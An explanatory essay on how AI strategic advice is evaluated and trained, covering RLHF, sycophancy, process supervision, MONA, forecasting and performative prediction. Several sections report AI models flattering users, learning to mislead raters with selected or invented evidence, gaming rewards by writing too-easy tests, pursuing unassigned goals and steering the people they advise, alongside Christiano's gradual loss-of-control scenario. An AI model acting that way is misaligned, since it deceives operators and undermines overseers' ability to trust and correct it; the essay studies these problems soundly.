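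Ideally, researchers would test a new model as capable as today's but trained only on old text, so that it had no information about recent events. Astral Codex Ten calls this the dream experiment for long-term forecasting. A few misdated web pages could still reveal what happened, so the developer would have to show that the training data contained none.

Even a backtest without leakage has no counterfactual, so the evaluator needs cases where the decision's effect was measured as well as its outcome, as in randomised trials. An evaluator could describe a job programme to an AI system, ask how much it raised employment compared with no programme, and check the answer against the trial's result. To avoid leakage, the evaluator would use trials that had finished but whose results were unpublished when the model's training data ended. A system that predicted many such effects well would have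 shown some skill at judging what an action changes. The labour ministry could learn a good deal from that record, because most such trials concern programmes for individuals like its jobseekers. The grocery chain would learn much less, since hardly anyone has run a trial of the choice it faces.

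## Approval in place of outcomes: how advice is graded and how models are trained

The grocery chain's directors can learn something about an AI system from its test scores, but they still have to decide whether to accept this particular recommendation. Nobody can show them its outcome, so they read the paper, ask questions and see whether they are convinced. AI developers rely on the same kind of approval, both to measure how good a system's advice is and to train the system to give better advice.

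### Services that buyers can't judge even afterwards

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni drew attention to *credence goods*, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs are the usual example. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) describe a mechanic who replaces an engine when a small adjustment would have fixed the problem. The car runs well afterwards, so its owner can't tell that the replacement was unnecessary.

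Sellers seem to exploit buyers' inability to evaluate what they buy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Consulting clients also can't accurately evaluate the advice they buy, according to Gallouj's *Asymmetry of information and the service relationship* (1997).

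Strategic advice is harder to judge than a car repair. The car's owner knows whether the car runs, and a warranty protects her if it doesn't. The grocery chain knows its profit in year five, but not whether price cuts would have earned more, so it wouldn't know when to claim on a warranty. The mechanic also knows what was wrong with the car. Economists usually model experts like this, who can diagnose the problem but may not be honest about it. An AI system that recommends home delivery may be honest and still not know whether delivery would earn more than price cuts.

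Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested language models as sellers of credence goods. In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A buyer whose problem was solved received 10, minus the price. When models played both roles and sellers weren't liable for failed treatments, no transaction succeeded, because the sellers set aggressive prices and the buyers stayed away. Had they bought, the sellers' choices would consistently have cheated them, though less so when the sellers were instructed to care about others.

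Markets worked much better when human sellers could choose an objective for their model and buyers could see it. This suggests that buyers who can't judge the advice may still be able to judge what the adviser is trying to achieve. But the objective in the experiment was an instruction that anyone could read. A commercial AI system's tendencies come largely from its training, so buyers can't read them in the same way.

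### Agreement with investors

The most common way to grade AI advice on strategy is to compare it with the judgement of experienced people. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, did this with the 138 text-only business plans from a start-up competition at a business school. Three to five venture capitalists or angel investors had already scored each plan. A language model then scored each plan three times on the same ten criteria, including the team, the finances and the size of the market, and the researchers averaged the results.

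The correlation between the model's scores and the judges' scores was 0.52, so the model's scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the judges' scores. Agreement was strongest on the finances (0.57) and weakest on how innovative the plan was (0.21). This is a little worrying for strategic advice, because a reader can check a financial plan against conventions, but the value of a new idea depends on what customers and competitors do later.

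In a second study, the researchers took ten plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. They also corrected the spelling in the original plans so that mistakes would not affect the result. About 250 people with investment experience then rated a mix of original and AI-written plans without knowing which were which. The AI-written plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, and evaluators were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The whole advantage came from comparisons with plans the accelerator had rejected, and the AI versions did about as well as the plans it had accepted.

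Csaszar and colleagues recognised that the evaluators' scores might mean little, so they checked them against the accelerator's decisions. Evaluators rated the original plans that the accelerator had accepted about 0.6 standard deviations above those it had rejected, which shows that the scores were more than noise. But the accelerator had also judged the plans before anyone knew how the businesses would do, so the check compares one group's approval with another's.

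A single verdict from a model can be very unstable. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had several models choose the better of two business models from the same industry, then repeated the question with the order reversed. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the most consistent model in the first of two studies, GPT-4 Turbo, made the same choice both times in 80.9% of pairs, while Claude 2 did so in 42.2%. In the second study, GPT-3.5 did so in 29.9%. Choosing at random would give the same answer both times in half of pairs, so the weaker models were mostly responding to the order in which the options appeared.

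When Doshi and colleagues combined many evaluations from different models, instructions and assumed roles, these biases largely cancelled out, and the correlation with human experts rose to about 0.67. The combined ranking and the experts chose the same best business model in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Averaging takes little effort, so an operator who asks an AI system to rank options should ask many times and vary the order in which the options are listed.

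### When the judges and the model make the same mistake

Experts and models may well share some mistakes, because both learned about business partly from the same books, articles and success stories. Shared mistakes would make their agreement weaker evidence that the advice is good.

Suppose a score has three independent parts. One is the plan's real quality, another is a taste that the judges and the AI system share, such as a liking for confident writing, and the third is the scorer's own noise. Let q and s be the shares of the variation in scores that come from quality and from shared taste, and suppose they are the same for both scorers. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

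q + s.

A correlation of 0.52 fits q = 0.52 and s = 0. The AI system's scores would then have a correlation of √0.52 ≈ 0.72 with real quality, which would be impressive. But a correlation of 0.52 fits q = 0 and s = 0.52 just as well, and the scores would then be uncorrelated with quality.

Averaging enough AI evaluations to remove the AI system's noise raises their correlation with the judges from 0.52 to 0.72 in both cases, so it doesn't help an operator tell the cases apart. The improvement that Doshi and colleagues found therefore shows that the noise shrank, but not whether the combined ranking is closer to the truth.

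The judges' accuracy also limits what agreement can prove. One of the three investors in the Kickstarter tournament did barely better than chance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only in a fairly regular environment where the expert has had long practice with feedback. A manager who has opened 20 warehouses has had that practice and can probably spot a bad plan for another. Few people have had it with pension reforms or mergers, so a judge's approval of those plans is weaker evidence that they are good.

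One study seems to measure more than agreement. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), Kleinert and Urbig found that AI-generated investment evaluations distinguished ventures that later raised money from those that didn't. Raising money is a real event, but it depends on investors' decisions, and a venture can raise money because investors like its pitch and then fail.

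Benchmarks of professional work have the same limit. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including financial managers and project managers. Experienced people from each occupation compare an AI system's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better. Mercor's AI Productivity Index includes management consulting and uses language models to grade answers against criteria written by experts. These methods are reasonable for a spreadsheet or a contract, where an expert can see most of what matters, but for a recommendation to enter a market, they measure whether the document looks like good professional work.

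Simulations avoid this by producing results of their own, as the battery company did. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarises recent benchmarks of this kind as showing that leading models write coherent strategies but have trouble adapting to change, responding to competitors and taking a distinctive position. A judge who reads a strategy only on the day the model writes it would notice its coherence but miss these later problems.

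### The fashionable side of every trade-off

Models and the people who grade them may both favor popular management ideas. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked models to choose a side in seven business tensions, such as whether a firm should compete by being different or by selling a standard product cheaply. The models mostly chose differentiation. They also favored using technology to help workers over using it to replace them, and long-term over short-term strategies. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the study ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

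Romasanta and colleagues expected the models' answers to vary if they reflected each company's circumstances, but the answers clustered on the same side. Rewording the question, asking for pros and cons, and adding more detail about the company had limited effect. The researchers think the models picked up the positive or negative associations of words in their training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds old-fashioned.

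The study didn't test whether the fashionable choices perform worse, so it doesn't show that the advice is bad on average. If differentiation is the better strategy for 80 out of every 100 firms, an adviser who always recommends it will be right 80% of the time, and will do better than one who studies each firm carefully and is right 70% of the time. But advice that would have been the same for any company contains no information about the grocery chain, which may be one of the 20 firms for which it is wrong.

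Models do sometimes respond to circumstances. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that describing an organisation's culture substantially changed the models' answers about sustainability, though by different amounts for different models. These changes aren't necessarily improvements. The study notes that the answers for organisations with a market-oriented culture contrast with earlier research, which suggested no relation between that culture and environmental performance. The models may have been responding to a stereotype of such companies.

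A model may also recommend one thing in an abstract choice and do another when it runs a simulated company. The models in the fashion study, which included GPT-5, favoured the long term on the whole, but in the battery simulation GPT-5 protected the profits of the old technology and neglected the new one. An operator can't safely infer a model's general behaviour from either test alone.

### More confident and no more accurate

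Advice can change how sure people are without making them more accurate. In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues and others consulted ChatGPT before everyone forecast again. The people who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse than the forecasts of those who talked to colleagues.

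The difference in accuracy deserves some caution because everyone was forecasting the same stock, Nvidia. If its price had jumped, the optimists might have been more accurate. But the rise in confidence doesn't depend on the price, and it is the more useful finding for a board. Colleagues may have disagreed with one another, which would remind a manager that the forecast could be wrong, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer.

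People are also poor at spotting wrong answers. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* describes a 2024 study in which participants accepted more than half of the incorrect AI-generated solutions as correct.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and telling it to pack its messages with information also made it more persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

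The models have improved since. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed minds more effectively than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. These experiments concern politics and charity, whereas a board spends longer on a decision and has its own figures to check. Still, when such a persuasive system wrote a board paper, the fact that directors find it convincing is weaker evidence that its advice is sound.

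### How approval becomes a training signal

Training is where approval has its largest effect, because the model learns from it. Developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
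4. The developer adjusts the first model so that it writes answers with higher scores more often.

A standard formula for the third step gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

For the grocery chain's question, suppose answer A recommends home delivery, answer B recommends price cuts, and 75 of 100 raters prefer A because it seems more thorough. The formula then gives r_A − r_B = ln(75/25) ≈ 1.1.

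In the fourth step, the developer usually adds a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that fully optimizes this objective multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). A model that began by recommending each option half the time has odds of 1. With β = 0.5, the odds become e^2.2 ≈ 9, so the model recommends delivery 90% of the time. With β = 0.25, it does so 99% of the time, even though a quarter of the raters didn't prefer delivery.

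If the chain finds in year five that delivery has cost it 15 million, nothing in the four steps changes, because they used only the raters' choice. The update rewarded whatever made A convincing. If that was a good estimate of the demand for delivery, the training also improved the advice, but if it was A's length and confident tone, the training taught the model to write long, confident papers.

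The developer has little choice but to use the early signal, raters' approval. A rater who compares six pairs of papers an hour for 1,500 hours a year will make 45,000 comparisons in the five years before the chain has one result. Even if the chain reported that result, it would be a poor signal, because profit in year five has many causes besides the advice, and the developer couldn't tell from one number which of the paper's 40 paragraphs was wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. If the developer rewarded high profits, it would reinforce whatever the model had written to companies that were already doing well.

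Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument about advice on relationships and personal goals. They want developers to offer an optional mode trained and tested on results such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal. Many of those results arrive within days or weeks, and researchers can measure some of them with standard questionnaires. But the paper acknowledges that developers rarely measure them, because they would have to follow up with people and the answers are hard to turn into frequent training signals. Following up on a company's strategy would take years, and there would still be no counterfactual to compare the outcome with.

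### Christiano's warning about measurable goals

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes where this could lead. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and making someone feel less uncertain is easier to measure than increasing their knowledge. When we can measure a result, we can try many methods and keep the ones that work. He argues that machine learning makes this search far more powerful, so we get much better at reaching measurable goals, while progress on goals that are hard to measure still relies on human reasoning and falls behind.

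At first this goes well, because the measures still track what people want. When a measure fails, people notice and fix it, as companies do with bad sales targets. Over time, Christiano argues, the searches become strong enough to raise the measure in ways that people can't recognise as failures. He expects a gradual loss of control that most people would find hard to identify. In one of his examples, investors who want to have an effect on the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had one.

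The argument is a stronger version of Goodhart's law. It assumes that systems will become better at raising the measure than people are at noticing that it has stopped working, and that nothing else will correct the error. The market may provide some correction, because companies that follow bad advice lose money and disappear. For strategy, though, that correction is slow and noisy, because luck can keep a badly advised firm ahead for a decade, and a ministry doesn't go bankrupt when one of its training programmes fails. It also works less well if all the competitors take advice from similar systems, because there is then no well-advised firm to win their customers.

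Christiano wrote without experimental evidence, but some now exists for the early part of his story. It concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them without good reason. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, days after releasing it because it flattered users excessively. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, the update had done well in tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

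The problem extends beyond one update. Anderson and colleagues cite studies in which models endorsed users' questionable views far more often than people did, and in which agreeable models made users more dependent on them. In one, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), participants rated the flattering answers as higher in quality, so training on ratings tends to produce more of them. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice, but their well-being hadn't improved when the researchers checked later.

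Flattery is a small problem for a board that wants objections, since it can ask the model for them. Csaszar and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike an employee, has no social inhibitions about contradicting a chief executive. When they asked GPT-4 to play devil's advocate, it gave them 15 reasonable objections to a business school's plan. But a board that asks for objections will always get some, so the directors still have to work out whether any of them is serious enough to reject the plan.

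A worse problem is a model that becomes better at getting wrong answers past a rater. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). They used human feedback to train models to answer questions about a long text and to write code. The people judging the answers had 3 to 10 minutes for each one, and the researchers knew the right answers. After training, the judges approved more of the answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the code. The models had learned, for example, to back a wrong answer with selected or invented evidence.

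The researchers could see this only because they had an answer key. A developer that trained a model on strategy papers would also see approval rise, but would have no key for checking whether the papers had improved. Wen and colleagues gave their judges little time. A board may take weeks, but its question is harder and it has no passage in which to look up the answer.

More capable models may not solve this. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues, based on experiments with language models as analysts, that the abilities that make a model a good analyst also leave it open to influences unrelated to the evidence. It attributes these biases to training objectives, which are in principle design choices. Researchers have proposed several alternative objectives.

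### Grading the reasoning

One proposal, called *process supervision*, is to grade the steps of an argument instead of its result. In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for it partly because it might work for tasks such as policy decisions and long-range forecasting, where there is no result to learn from. A rater might approve the household count in the grocery chain's paper, mark down a sales figure from the wrong country, and reject a conclusion that doesn't follow.

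The best-known test comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one checking model on human labels for each step of a solution and another only on whether the final answer was right. They then used each model to pick the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, and the other for 72%. The researchers had to collect about 800,000 step labels.

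That result may not carry over to strategy. In mathematics, a competent person can tell whether each line follows from the one before, and researchers could use the final answers to confirm that grading the steps had worked. In a strategy paper, raters can check most of the steps but not the most important one. Suppose raters can verify four steps of a paper, but the fifth, that delivery will keep more customers than price cuts, is as likely to be wrong as right. The recommendation will then be right only half the time. Raters who don't know whether the fifth step is right will reward the most convincing version of it. Because there is no answer key, nobody can test whether advisers whose reasoning gets high marks give better advice.

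Process supervision limits some of the damage. When raters mark a system down for every invented source, it gets less reward for inventing them, and when a paper's steps are visible and checkable, the directors can challenge them. But process supervision takes up the experts' time and excludes any good idea they don't understand well enough to approve.

### Approving each step before its results are known

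Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in a 2025 paper of the same name. It addresses a problem with training AI systems that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so a system can learn to take an early step that makes a later reward easier to get. MONA gives a step no credit for later rewards. Instead, an overseer looks ahead, judges how useful the step is likely to be and rewards it immediately.

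Suppose an AI system helps the labour ministry in two steps. It first proposes the indicator by which the ministry will judge its programmes, then recommends a programme and receives that programme's score on the indicator as its reward. The programmes would score 0.4 on employment after three years, a sound indicator, and 0.9 on the number of people who complete a course, an easy one. Ordinary training teaches the system to propose course completions, because the later score also counts towards the first step. Under MONA, the system's only reward for the first step is the overseer's approval. If the overseeing official gives employment 0.8 and course completions 0.3, the system learns to propose employment.

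One experiment in the MONA paper has the same structure. A model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code, and its reward depended on whether the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. The model trained with MONA didn't, and its code was more often correct.

A system trained with MONA can't discover a good plan whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee, because later success never reinforces the plan's early steps. This limitation matters less for strategic advice than for a game or a factory, where later success is easy to measure. The overseer's approval still has to be right. MONA stops a system from arranging its own later rewards, but not from winning approval with a single paper that is persuasive on first reading. Most operators now receive AI advice as single papers. The ministry also has to keep the overseer's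 approval independent of later results. If officials approved whichever indicator later gave high scores, the system would again have an incentive to propose an easy one.

### Learning from forecasts that have come true or failed

Developers can train a model on forecasts without relying on anyone's approval. They collect questions about events, have the model give probabilities, and reward it by the Brier score once the answers are known. Benjamin Turtel, Danny Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using questions from a prediction market and related news headlines. A fairly small model learned to match or beat the accuracy of much larger ones such as OpenAI's o1. Its probabilities also became much better calibrated, meaning events it gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time.

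This signal corrects the overconfidence that approval encourages. Suppose a plan of a certain kind meets its first-year target 70% of the time. A forecast of 95% may impress a rater, but its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and lower is better. Over thousands of questions, overconfidence worsens a model's average score.

Training on outcomes is limited to questions whose answers are known. Developers need thousands of questions that resolve soon, so they favour events a few weeks or months ahead, with a clear rule for deciding the answer. A model could learn from these how often companies miss their first-year sales targets, which would be useful to the grocery chain's directors. It would learn much less about how the results of delivery and price cuts would differ in year five, because no resolved question covers that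 difference. Developers could add randomised trials, which do measure effects, but there are thousands of these at best, and they rarely test a whole company's strategy.

Training a model on raters' preferences might also undo what it gained from earlier training on resolved forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions after its initial training on text, but much less so after later training that included human feedback. To avoid this, a developer could keep a separate forecasting model that raters never grade, and have the model that writes the paper quote its probabilities unchanged. The first-year order forecast that directors read would then come from a model trained on real outcomes, even if the argument for home delivery beside it was written by a model trained to win readers' approval.

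## Acting on advice that cannot be checked first

The grocery chain is losing customers now, so its directors have to decide years before anyone could tell whether home delivery beats price cuts. Waiting is also a choice, because carrying on as before has its own results. Whatever they do will change the facts they bring to the AI system next year.

### How one answer shapes the next question

Strategic advice usually works as a loop. The AI system answers a question, the operator acts on the answer, the situation changes, and the operator asks again with the new facts.

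Suppose home delivery costs 40 million to build and will then bring in 30 million more than price cuts would. The advice to build it is wrong, because it leaves the chain 10 million worse off than if it had cut prices. The chain follows the advice and spends 25 million in the first year on warehouses that nobody else would buy. When the directors ask again, finishing the service costs another 15 million and will still bring in 30 million more than price cuts, so the AI system correctly advises them to go on. A reviewer who looked only at the second answer would miss the mistake in the first.

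The loop also changes the evidence. After three years of home delivery, the chain has its best data on households that order online and little on the shoppers who left for the discounter. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle for machine-learning models. A model's predictions influence the environment, which then produces the data developers use to retrain it.

### Can a system that only answers questions steer events?

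The AI system in this loop never buys a van itself, and people have argued for years about whether that makes it safe. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accused the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about advanced AI, of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action scores best on some measure, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays the calculation. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives his argument in full.

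Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that it could advance by tricking her. He thought programmers could build even a very capable AI this way, by leaving out the instruction to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that displaying the answer is harder than it sounds. If a chess computer advises moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of possible games. Somebody has to program the computer to pick an explanation a person can follow, and it would then choose its words by predicting their effect on the reader, which is already a way of acting on the world. He also pointed out that people often remove the human step when it is slow or costly, as in high-frequency trading.

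Researchers call an AI system that acts only by answering questions an *oracle*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that even this narrow design is hard to control. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists two ways an oracle could go wrong while only answering questions. Its answers might lead users to ask easier questions, or might make the world easier to predict.

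*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, revives the idea of an AI system without goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. They suggest using it to help human researchers and as a guardrail against AI agents.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether anything selects the answers for their effects on people. Training on approval does, because it rewards answers that readers approve of, so today's chatbots are not tools in Karnofsky's sense. This doesn't mean they have a five-year plan of their own for the grocery chain. But Google Maps is harmless because a driver with a bad route finds out within the hour, and the directors can't rely on that safeguard because they won't find out so soon if their advice is bad. Even a perfect tool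 would shape the chain's future, since the chain builds what the tool recommends.

### A mistaken adviser or one with aims of its own

Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them. If such a system gave strategic advice, bad results probably wouldn't reveal the problem to its operator.

Suppose the directors see a 1% chance that their AI system favours certain options for reasons of its own, such as options that make the chain more dependent on software. Suppose also that an honest system's advice fails 45% of the time, and that the advice of a system with such reasons fails 60% of the time. After one failure, the directors should raise their estimate from 1% to 1.3%. Ten decisions would take the chain 20 years, and if six of them failed, the estimate should rise from 1% to 1.6%. This calculation assumes that the directors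 can recognise a failure, which they can't without Y(0).

Decision-makers can learn a little more from the direction of the errors. Honest mistakes should fall in both directions, while an AI pursuing an aim would err mostly in one. But a bias toward fashionable strategies, picked up from training text, would also push errors one way, and the pattern can't show which is the cause.

The directors could learn more by experimenting on the system than by waiting for outcomes. If they suspect the system of favouring software, they can rewrite the case so that price cuts need the expensive software and delivery doesn't, then ask both versions many times. If the system tends to recommend whichever option needs the software, they have found a problem in an afternoon. This test finds only the aims the directors think to look for, and a capable system might recognise it as a test.

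### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even an AI system with no aims can affect the outcomes it forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

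They illustrate the consequences with a biased coin, which we can turn into a new delivery depot. Suppose the depot has a 70% chance of success when the forecast is a noncommittal 50%. Managers staff the depot more generously when the forecast is higher, so each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the real chance:

chance of success = 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%).

A forecast of 70% is now too low, because the forecast itself raises the chance to 74%. If the developer retrains the model on that result, the model forecasts 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the chance both settle at 75%.

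| Forecast | Actual chance of success | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Perdomo and colleagues call the 75% forecast *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it. The 83% forecast is *performatively optimal*, because it has the lowest error of all. It overstates the depot's chances, but it also makes success more certain and therefore easier to predict. Training a model on its real-world score could therefore make its forecasts exaggerated.

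Retraining converges here because the depot reacts only weakly to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges when the error measure is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the world. Otherwise, it may never converge. If each extra point in the forecast raised the real chance by more than a point, each round of retraining would miss by more than the last.

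Some forecasts are useful because they prompt action that makes them wrong. If an AI system warns the labour ministry of an electrician shortage, and the ministry trains enough electricians to prevent it, anyone who scores the forecast against the outcome will mark it as a mistake.

An accurate forecast can also do harm. Suppose that when the AI system forecasts that a depot will fail, the chain gives the depot few drivers and it fails 90% of the time. When the system forecasts success, the chain staffs the depot fully and it succeeds 60% of the time. A 90% forecast of failure and a 60% forecast of success are both accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the scoring favours the forecast that makes the depot more likely to fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that predictors can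 shape the data and still be practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and asks whether such predictors are valuable.

A later overview by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes *learning* how the world works from *steering* the world. They use the term *performative power* for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A consultant with ten clients has little of it, but an AI system that tells thousands of grocers that delivery is the future may have enough to make that prediction come true.

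### An adviser scored only on unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive to steer. Most of the time, people read the oracle's answer and the oracle gets no reward for it. Occasionally, at random, an automated system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer against the result. If E is this hiding event, the reward is

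R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody ever saw the forecast.

They tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the company earned its basic profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company with a basic profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Ordinary retraining on the published results would have raised the forecast, and the profit with it, from 6 to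 7.8 to 8.9 and eventually to 10.5, where the forecast would be accurate.

6 is the useful number for a company that wants to know how it would do if nobody reacted to a forecast. This kind of forecast is a poor fit for strategic advice, because the operator wants to know what will happen if it does react. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work helps only if doctors try the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Similarly, asking about a delivery service would help only if the grocery chain built the service without having read the advice.

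The ministry could leave one answer in ten unread. With 12 decisions a year, it would score about one answer a year, four years after the decision, and it would make that decision without help. It also couldn't ask another oracle in the meantime, because the first oracle might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. The ministry could then read every answer, but the answers would be only as good as the system's model of that world.

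Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a second design in the same paper, in which the oracle can only choose from a short list of safe answers and people always read its choice. They warn against using this design for questions where naming an unlikely option can make it likely. "Which market will we succeed in?" is such a question if the company then puts all its money into the market the oracle names.

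A more practical suggestion for choosing research projects is for the funder to pay for both the oracle's pick and another project drawn at random from the list, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick did. A ministry with a shortlist of ten pilot schemes could do the same. One pair would show very little because luck affects the results, but pairs from several years would begin to show whether the AI system chooses better than a lottery.

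### How likely the advice has to be right

An operator that can't wait for pairs of projects can at least work out how much confidence it needs. Let G be what the chain gains if the advice is right and L what it loses if the advice is wrong, both compared with the best alternative. If p is the chance that the advice is right, following it pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

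p > L/(G + L).

If delivery would earn 10 million more than price cuts when the advice is right and 40 million less when it is wrong, the threshold is 40/(40 + 10) = 80%. For a change the chain can easily reverse, with a possible gain of 10 million and a possible loss of 1 million, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The rule treats a loss of 40 million as four times as bad as a loss of 10 million. If a loss of 40 million would bankrupt the chain, the directors should use a larger L.

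The difficulty is estimating p, the chance that this particular recommendation is right. No test described so far measures it, and the system's own estimate is not enough to establish it. If the directors can say only that p is between 55% and 85%, they cannot use the rule to decide when the threshold is 80%.

Decision makers can often lower the threshold by limiting the loss. Suppose the chain spends 2 million on a pilot in two towns before deciding on the rest. If delivery is a bad idea, the pilot shows this three times in four, and the chain loses only the 2 million. Otherwise it goes ahead and loses 42 million. The average loss is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 42 = 12 million. If delivery is a good idea, the chain gains 10 − 2 = 8 million. The threshold falls to 12/(12 + 8) = 60%.

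But that assumes the chain never drops a good service because of the pilot. Strategies that pay off late look bad early, so suppose the chain wrongly drops half of the good ones. The average gain from a good service then falls to 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 million, and the threshold goes back up to 12/15 = 80%. A pilot is most useful when failure shows early, for example if the chain loses money on every order, and least useful for investments that everyone expects to lose money at first.

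### Earlier evidence, a second model, or no

The directors can also estimate p by starting from evidence that doesn't depend on the AI system. Suppose other grocers' experience suggests a 40% chance that delivery is the better choice. The AI system's recommendation would raise this to 80% only if the system were six times as likely to recommend delivery when delivery is the better choice as when it is the worse one. Reaching the 60% needed with a good pilot would take a ratio of 2.25. Nobody knows this ratio for real strategic advice, but the directors can rule out high values if the system recommends delivery to almost every grocer they describe to it.

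When earlier evidence for a piece of advice is strong, it hardly matters whether an AI system gave it. Indian textile firms could adopt daily quality checks, whoever suggested them, because factories elsewhere had long used such checks. A firm that asks for a strategy nobody has tried has no such evidence to rely on.

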